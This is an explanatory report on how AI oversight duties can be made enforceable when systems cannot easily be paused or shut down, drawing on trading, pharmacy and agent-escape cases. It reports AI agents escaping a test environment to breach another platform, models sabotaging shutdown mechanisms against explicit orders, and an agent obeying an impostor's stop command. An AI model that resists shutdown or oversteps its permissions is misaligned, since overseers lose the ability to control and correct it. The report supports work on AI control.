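# Enforcing AI oversight duties when the system cannot be paused or shut down

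## What an oversight duty asks for, and what it takes to stop an AI system

An AI oversight duty requires an organisation to supervise an AI system and to intervene when the system goes wrong. The duty may come from a statute, a regulator's order or a contract. A duty to intervene rests on the assumption that someone can halt the system and will do so in time. That assumption can fail because the organisation has no technical means of halting the system, or because it has the means but has given nobody the job of using them.

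Stopping an AI system takes both knowledge of the harm and control of the system, and in a July 2026 breach no single organisation had both. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were running as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts under limited human supervision. Hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Even a perfect off switch at OpenAI would have gone unused during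 the intrusion, because OpenAI had not noticed the harm and Hugging Face, which had, did not control the agents.

### Provider, deployer, pause, shutdown, safe state

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market; American sources call it the developer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank that runs another company's agent in its payments department. One firm can be both, as OpenAI was in July. The distinction matters because a deployer such as a bank or hospital often encounters the harm before the provider does, but the provider controls the model.

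Pausing a system suspends its activity and keeps its state, so that it can resume from the same point. Shutting it down ends its running processes, so that restarting it requires a new decision. Neither term covers the condition of everything the system was connected to, so engineers and lawmakers also use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and the halt itself causes none.

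On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment killed 47 people. Perez uses the case to show that regulators had to govern how a stopped train stays stopped. Halting an AI agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another poses the same sort of problem. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define the phrase.

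### Where a system can be halted

A language model only produces output. A separate program, often called a harness, reads that output and acts on it. If a user asks the model to send an email, the model outputs a request to send it, and the harness, which has access to the email account, sends it. Anyone who wants to stop the system can therefore act on the model, the harness, or whatever the harness needs to reach the outside world.

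Perez lists six sites, from the model down to the electricity supply. The table regroups them, separates credentials from network access, and adds the supply contract, because a provider can end a customer's use without touching any machine.

| Where the halt applies | What it stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Provider |
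| The program around the model | New actions by that program | Tasks it has handed to other services; a second copy started elsewhere | Deployer or its cloud operator |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | New use of the accounts they open | Actions a service accepted before the cut | Deployer and the services that issue them |
| Network connection | Contact with outside services | Local processes; orders already sent | Whoever runs the servers |
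| Computing hardware and its power | Everything on those machines | Copies on other machines; effects elsewhere | Data centre or cloud operator |
| Supply contract | One customer's right to use the system | The system for every other customer | Provider |

Most of the difficulty lies in the third column. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* observes that if an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and the business has to find out whether the money is pending, gone or still recoverable. The same article reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that an emergency control may have to restrict network access and cut the link between an agent and the infrastructure running its model, because ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.

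Stopping an agent can even start a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a task that starts when a regular signal from the agent goes missing, so stopping the agent before cancelling the task triggers it. The paper proposes a coordinated shutdown. The surrounding environment records all the work the agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions that work relies on. A shutdown controller uses those records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access in the right order, and an independent verifier then checks for processes still running. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. It also cannot reach anything that has passed outside the evaluator's control.

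Even within a single program, "stop" has to be defined. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that after a stop, no tool starts, no new request goes to the model, every open request for human approval lapses, and any helper agents stop too. A program that checks for a stop order only once per step can start one more tool after the order arrives. Checking before every tool and every request prevents this. If someone kills a run just before it installs the code that handles kill signals, the command it was running continues.

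Credential revocation means cancelling the passwords or keys through which a system acts. It is among the most useful halts because it works without the model's cooperation, but it does not take effect at once. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) splits it into two stages. First the issuer stops granting or widening authority, and then each outside service separately blocks the old authority. Between the two stages, an action that the agent was already entitled to take can still go through. Once every service has blocked the old authority and all late actions are accounted for, the organisation can show that the agent has no authority left to commit new actions, but not that every process has ended. Revocation also does not undo anything the agent has already done.

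Cutting the power, the apparent last resort for stopping an AI system, is easy when the system runs on one known set of machines. "You literally unplug a cable," says Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in an interview with Peter Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). Vermeer calls doing this on a global scale almost impossible. Perez notes that power cuts can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

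Telling a system to stop differs from any of these halts because an instruction is only text, which the model processes along with the rest of its input. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, that ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, even under explicit orders to allow the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs for the worst of them. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved the order into the system prompt, the standing instruction that ranks above anything the user types.

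Those trials put models in contrived situations, so they do not show how often deployed systems resist shutdown. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Agents also obey stop orders from people who have no authority to give them. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An organisation with a duty to provide a reliable stop therefore cannot depend on the model's own response to the order. It needs a control outside the model that the agent has no permission to alter and that checks who is giving the order. Even external controls can fail, as they did when the July agents got past the ones OpenAI had placed around them.

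### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional arrangement as much as a device. He asks what can be halted, where, how fast and with what side effects (technical affordances); who may halt it (interruption authority); what evidence justifies the halt (epistemic triggers); and whose knowledge counts in deciding (epistemic standing). From here on, this report uses "stopping capability" for the technical means, "stopping authority" for the recognised power of a named person or body to order a stop, and "trigger" for the evidence or event that permits or obliges someone to act.

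His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, for which all four questions are easy to answer. The button stops the escalator at once, usually without danger, and anyone present may press it. The trigger is a visible hazard, such as a rider's clothing caught in the steps, that takes no expertise to recognise.

On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People also press the button when they shouldn't. A prankster who does so can throw riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its buttons until an escalator there strangled a rider.

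Each answer is harder to give for an AI agent. Halting one component may leave the rest running. It is often unsettled who has the authority to stop the agent; IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has it when the agent is part of a business software package. The evidence may be a long series of steps, each reasonable in isolation. As for knowledge, Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child who can see the fire but has no account on the system and no way to stop it.

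Perez's questions concern who is allowed to stop a system, but an oversight duty has to specify who is required to stop it. Everyone at Davis station was allowed to press the button, and the twenty-minute delay still happened.

### Time to stop

The same accident can be measured. Time to stop is the sum of three intervals:

time to stop = time to detect the problem + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect

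At Davis station, the hazard was visible immediately and the button would have worked immediately, so nearly all the delay came from deciding to press it. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though the machine itself was no faster than before. At OpenAI, the delay was in detecting the intrusion, which took eight days from its start. With a heavy train, the delay comes after the brakes are applied, because the train takes a long distance to stop.

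Detection requires understanding a signal as well as receiving it. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received several alarms and attributed them to a familiar, harmless fault. The alarms came from a toxic release that killed four workers. Decision can also fail when everything else is in place. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

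Stopping an AI system prevents harm only if it takes less time than the harm does. If an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, the owner cannot stop it in time. Someone has to have already shortened a step such as detecting the problem or deciding to stop. Better monitoring shortens detection. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. Chemical plants shorten the decision by shutting down automatically at a preset threshold.

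Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a more drastic arrangement to Hall, in which each data-centre chip would stop running unless it received a message every minute. This would remove the need to send a stop order into a failing system. Someone would still have to decide to withhold the message, possibly before the facts were clear, so the delay caused by human decision-making would remain.

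### When a duty to stop is enforceable

A rule can demand a stop and still give a court or regulator nothing to enforce. This reference uses a test of its own, with five parts:

1. A named duty-holder: the rule identifies the organisation or office that must act.
2. A specified act: it tells that party what to do, for instance to suspend use or cancel access.
3. Feasibility: the party can perform the act with means it controls, before the harm is complete.
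4. An observable breach: people outside the organisation can find out whether it acted.
5. A sanction: someone has the power to impose a consequence for failing to act.

Korean law shows how the first two can be missing. Under one statute, the head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, but no particular agency has to make the request. A newer Korean act requires AI companies to maintain a system that "monitors and responds to" safety accidents, but a company could respond in many ways that leave the AI running.

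Whether a deployer can meet an oversight duty depends on which controls it holds. It can revoke the credentials it issued but usually cannot control the provider's servers, so it usually could not meet a duty to "shut down the model". A deployer can also make its duty easier to meet by delegating less to the AI system. In joint guidance with five partner agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, as these may carry less risk than an agent.

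A breach is harder to observe than it seems, because a dashboard that shows no activity proves little while other services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill in which the organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. It calls for running the drill on agents working as a team, because the July agents did together what tests of single agents could miss. If outsiders can inspect the results, a regulator can check whether the organisation is able to stop its agents as it promised.

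Without a sanction, cooperation lasts only as long as the parties want to cooperate. One participant in the campaign against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, recalled that the volunteer coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

One narrow American rule comes close to meeting the whole test. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using it. The provider controls its own licences, outsiders can look for missing labels, and government lawyers may sue. But the system keeps running for every other licensee, so an enforceable duty can still halt very little.

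The test separates two failures, missing capability and missing accountability. Capability is missing when someone has a duty to stop the system but lacks the technical means. Accountability is missing when the means exist but nobody is authorised, obliged or willing to use them, typically because the rule names no duty-holder, requires no particular act, or sets no consequence for inaction. Perez found both failures when he coded 1,213 recorded AI incidents. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition covers missing capability but not an organisation that could have stopped its system and did not.

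In practice, each failure can be mistaken for the other. An organisation that says its system went rogue implies that controlling it was technically impossible. In Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury objected to that reading of the July breach, arguing that talk of a big off switch lets the industry avoid the fact that agents "are being given tools and credentials they do not need". The person or team that granted those credentials could have withheld them.

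When an organisation appoints a human overseer but gives that person a button that stops only part of the system, a defect in the system can look like the overseer's failure. The overseer holds the duty on paper and can be blamed after an accident, but disciplining them would not fix the defect. Perez cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight, in which Ben Green concluded that the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

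A company's unwillingness to shut a system down can also leave it unable to do so. A shutdown costs money and weakens the company's competitive position, and Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial. A company that never expects to use a switch has little reason to build or test it, and can then be unable to stop the system when an accident happens. Whether that inability excuses the company is a separate legal question, and the answer may depend on what the company could have built before the accident.

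## Knight Capital and the trading rules that require a way to halt

A US securities broker that has no way to stop its own faulty orders can be breaking the law before anything goes wrong. The market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to build controls that block such orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first enforced the rule against the broker Knight Capital Americas (SEC, 2013). On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

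Knight's software followed fixed instructions and used no AI. It is still a case of missing capability, because the firm had a duty to block erroneous orders and the system that sent them had no adequate control for doing so.

### 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A counter tracked how many shares the smaller orders had bought or sold, so that the system would stop once it had filled the customer's order.

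The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that tracked filled shares to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If reactivated, Power Peg would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

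In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight began installing the code on its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

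At 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before trading opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. The firm therefore had 89 minutes when it could have found the fault before it lost any money.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent out orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

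When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

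After 9:30 a.m., the technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

**About 10:15 a.m.** The SEC gives no clock time for the halt, but says the episode lasted approximately 45 minutes. In that time, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors were also affected, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

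In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

### What Knight lacked

Knight had checks at several points before an order reached SMARS, but very few at the point where orders left for the market. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered, which would have shown 212 orders turning into millions. Knight also had no firm-wide limit on its financial exposure that would automatically cut off new orders. It had the technical ability to build one, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

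Knight also had no written procedure for handling a serious incident. It relied on its technology staff to find the cause in a live system, and they tried to fix the problem before containing it. The SEC concluded that these staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

That last finding makes it harder to classify the case as one of missing capability. The SEC did not find that disconnection was impossible, and Knight did eventually stop the orders. An automatic limit would have stopped them without relying on anyone's judgement. Without one, someone had to decide to disconnect a major broker from the market in its busiest minutes, and nobody had told the staff when to do so. People could see the symptom almost immediately, but most of the 45 minutes passed before anyone made an effective decision.

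Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The American rule

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), covers any broker with access to an exchange. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside appropriate limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. These checks apply before an order enters the market, so a working control can reject it without a human decision.

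The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it cannot assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system. It must review the controls at least once a year and keep records of each review. Its chief executive must personally certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm did the review.

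The rule passes all five parts of the test for an enforceable duty. It names the broker and the chief executive. It requires a specific act, rejecting certain orders, which the broker can do with systems it controls. Outsiders can observe a breach because the broker must keep a written description of its controls for examiners. The chief executive's certification is based on periodic tests of those controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers. The SEC can impose penalties.

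The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC dated Knight's breach from July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

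Such a signature gives an executive a reason to ask questions, but its value depends on the review behind it. Knight's reviewers checked an inventory. The SEC could have charged the same breach in 2011 but brought its case only after the loss.

### The European kill function

The European Union's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have an explicit means of halting, as well as limits on orders.

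| Article of RTS 6 | What the firm must do | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | Slow detection |
| 15(3) | Disable a trading system automatically after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on | Slow decisions |
| 2 | Give compliance staff constant contact with whoever can use the kill function, or direct access to it | Unclear authority |
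| 12 | Be able to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues | Slow or partial halts |
| 14(3) | Ensure that a shutdown does not create disorderly trading | Harm from the halt itself |
| 9 | Assess its own systems and compliance every year, and remedy any deficiencies | Controls that exist on paper |

Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because it cannot cancel orders selectively otherwise. Under Article 9, internal auditors check the yearly assessment if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. Article 10 requires stress tests at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

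Firms asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, whether Article 12 required a single kill switch for everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures, provided that one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Trading venues must operate a kill function too, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, so an exchange can act even if a firm's systems have failed. A venue uses it when a member requests it because the member is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

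A kill function alone might not have saved Knight much money, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and Knight's became completed trades almost as fast as SMARS sent them. The automatic cut-off in Article 15(3) is better suited to this kind of failure, since Power Peg kept repeating the same action without end.

### Citigroup in 2022

Citigroup Global Markets, the American bank's London trading arm, had many of the controls that Knight lacked. Its accident on 2 May 2022 started with a typing error rather than a software fault, and tested whether those controls would stop a bad order in time.

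The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The field the trader used to check the total should have exposed the mistake, but a price feed was down and the field displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the expected number.

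At 08:56 the system showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader did not read the full list and overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits set as "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. After a few more rejections, $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in small portions.

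Within six seconds the algorithmic system issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally watched for them was unstaffed because of leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. Staff on the covering desk were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why European share prices were falling. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. A risk team emailed the covering desk about the problem at 09:31.

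By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. It lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million.

The erroneous trading lasted under 14 minutes, compared with 45 at Knight, and the loss was about a tenth as large. Automatic controls provided most of the protection, blocking or suspending about $418 billion of the original $444 billion in orders, although some of the suspended orders had already begun to trade. Alerts came within seconds, as RTS 6 requires, but nobody acted on them. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the error and another three and a half to get the order cancelled.

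The FCA concluded that one further hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, but the London desk did not get one until eleven days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. It had been ineffective since March 2020, when staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic and never reviewed the change.

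The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that supervisors repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls from 2018 onwards and that internal audits found weaknesses. The firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its own reviews found. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA. An inspecting regulator can know about a weakness for years yet impose a penalty only after it causes an accident.

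### Why the model works in trading

Orders reach an exchange through a few controlled points, and the exchange itself is another. The American rule places the financial limits at the broker, and RTS 6 requires even clients with direct electronic access to pass through checks that only their provider can set. AI agents often have no such gateway. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for the financial technology industry, points out that firms build their systems to survive the loss of a data centre. If someone shuts down one site, traffic may move to another region, so this redundancy also makes a service harder to halt. A deployer can use the harness as a gateway, but only if the agent has no other route to the outside world.

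An order also waits for some time before it becomes a trade, and the firm can cancel it during that time. Completed trades generally stand, however, and Knight and Citigroup both had to bear the cost of theirs. An email has no comparable waiting period once an agent has sent it. An organisation could hold an agent's actions in a queue before releasing them, but it would lose some of the speed it adopted the agent for.

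Limits on price, size and capital give a trading system triggers it can calculate. Many harmful acts by an agent, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person, do not exceed any numerical limit. The trading rules should therefore be easiest to apply to agents that make payments or place trades, and hardest to apply to agents that do general office work.

The American rule's requirement of exclusive control poses a further difficulty. Duffus and May (2026) observe in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that banks answer to the regulator for AI they generally get from outside vendors, and that a manager named as a system's owner has no real authority over it unless the vendor contract grants it. They add that a bank needs a tested way to carry on without the system. A shutdown switch is useless in practice if management will not turn off a failing model because essential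 work would stop.

Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, so they have an interest in banks feeling unprepared. In the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared in either model shutoff procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators.

### Financial regulators on halting AI in 2026

American bank supervisors have not extended the trading rules' halt requirement to AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. Duffus and May report that it is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. Banks must still govern those systems under their own risk practices, but examiners have no specific standard for testing whether the systems can be stopped.

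The Bank of England went further in public on 30 June, when its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a central banking conference in Portugal that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Earlier in June, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had called for tighter safeguards against the risks of agents.

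Breeden worried that many agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way. Their combined selling could then destabilise the market even if every firm stayed within its own limits, and a kill function inside one firm would do little to stop it. The Bank was running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design encourage such herding, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She said firms were then using autonomous AI in trading mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

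The Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised the danger again in November, warning that autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and shortages of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, the FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

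Because exchanges already provide a control point, a market-wide halt could stop agents' trades without anyone reaching the agents. It would not stop agents from making payments or doing other work that never passes through an exchange.

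## Rite Aid's unchecked face recognition system and the order that banned it

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from October 2012 to July 2020, according to Fortune (2023). The system wrongly flagged customers thousands of times. Rite Aid learned of the errors early on but stopped using the system only when journalists were about to publish a story. Unlike Knight, which had no adequate control for halting its orders, Rite Aid could have switched its system off in any store on any day. It had no procedure that would lead anyone to do so, which makes this a case of missing accountability.

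The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) used the company's own alert records and internal documents to describe how the system performed. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use* (2023) reports that Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said it had only run a pilot in a limited number of stores. According to the complaint, Rite Aid later expanded the pilot, and the FTC's settlement announcement put the total at hundreds of stores.

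### How the system worked

Rite Aid bought the technology from one vendor and later switched to another. The vendors ran it for Rite Aid, at its direction, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

Store staff built a watchlist of people the company suspected of theft or other crimes. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Their pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and occasionally the police or news reports. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

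Cameras photographed customers as they entered or moved through a store. The software compared each picture with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score, which estimated how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. When the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction but usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was "Approach and Identify," which meant employees should ask the person to leave and call the police if the person refused.

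Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was accurate, so in theory a human checked every alert. Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never confirmed that these employees had received it. The training did not teach them how to compare faces, and it mentioned false matches briefly or not at all.

### The false matches and who bore them

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for most alerts. In the same period, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. Over five days, one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country.

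In May 2020, staff in the Bronx, New York, uploaded a picture that generated over 1,000 alerts by July. These made up nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that time, and more than 99% of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts. They entered "Bad Match" each time, but Rite Aid kept using the picture.

Employees acting on false matches followed customers around stores, searched them, and accused them of theft in front of family or colleagues. They told some to leave before they could buy medicine. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so upset. In another store, employees called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

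Rite Aid's choice of stores affected who faced these risks. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest racial or ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Alerts with low confidence scores were more often wrong. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas, and alerts for people with typically female names, were significantly more likely to have low scores. The FTC's evidence that the software made more mistakes about these groups is indirect because Rite Aid never measured accuracy by race or sex.

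### What Rite Aid did not check

The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid did not ask that vendor for test results or measure the rate of false matches during the pilot. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no evidence of accuracy, although it already had reason to know about the errors.

Rite Aid required watchlist pictures to have even lighting and show a face turned towards the camera, but staff regularly added pictures that failed these standards, including blurry ones taken at night. A company executive told a vendor that one picture had caused dozens of false alerts on the day staff uploaded it. The picture carried an instruction to contact the police.

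Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second system did, and company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but they failed to do so for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Rite Aid did not enforce the policy. It also did not require employees to check a customer's identification before making the customer leave, and most watchlist entries had no name to check it against.

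Without these records, Rite Aid could not calculate an error rate, so it had no trigger for stopping the system. Employees could dismiss individual alerts, but no number of dismissals would automatically lead to a review of the system. When an alert's instructions were to observe a customer or offer help, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid did not respond with better training or supervision.

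An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Media attention later ended the programme. Reuters reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020 and found the system in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo. Input's *Rite Aid has turned off hundreds of facial recognition cameras* reports that the company switched off its cameras within a week of receiving Reuters' questions. Rite Aid told Reuters that the system had reduced violence, but the FTC argued that any benefits to customers did not outweigh the harm.

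Detection was therefore quick, and the halt itself took a week at most. The decision took years and made up nearly all of the time to stop. This fits a pattern in Perez's incident data, where the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional.

### The 2024 order

A federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 26 February 2024. The detailed duties are in an attachment, which the FTC issued on 5 March as its own decision, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The duties took effect when the FTC published that decision.

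The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance in any shop, pharmacy or online store for five years, until about March 2029. Rite Aid also may not hire a contractor to run such a system or help anyone else use one in those places. The order still allows ordinary security cameras and systems that identify employees who have consented.

Rite Aid had 45 days to delete all customer photos and videos used in or collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived even partly from them. It then had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days it also had to identify the other companies that had received the material, instruct them to delete it and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid did not have to do this for government bodies, so the police could keep any pictures it had given them.

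The FTC's model deletion orders go back to its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. If a company only had to delete the photos, it could keep a model trained on them and continue to benefit from data it should not have used.

**Conditions on later use.** After the ban ends, Rite Aid may use face recognition again only if it has a monitoring programme in place. The same applies at any time to other systems that identify or track customers by physical traits, such as their voice or the way they walk. The order includes a discontinuation duty, meaning an obligation to end the use of a system that fails set conditions, whether or not it has a stop function. Rite Aid must not deploy a system, or must discontinue it, in either of two situations:

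- It lacks competent and reliable scientific evidence that the system's results are likely to be accurate.
- It has reason to believe that inaccurate results risk causing customers substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe distress, and changes to the programme do not substantially eliminate that risk in good time.

The order thus requires Rite Aid to discontinue any such system whose risks it cannot control. The FTC wrote in its advice to businesses about the case that, in this situation, "the company must shut the system down".

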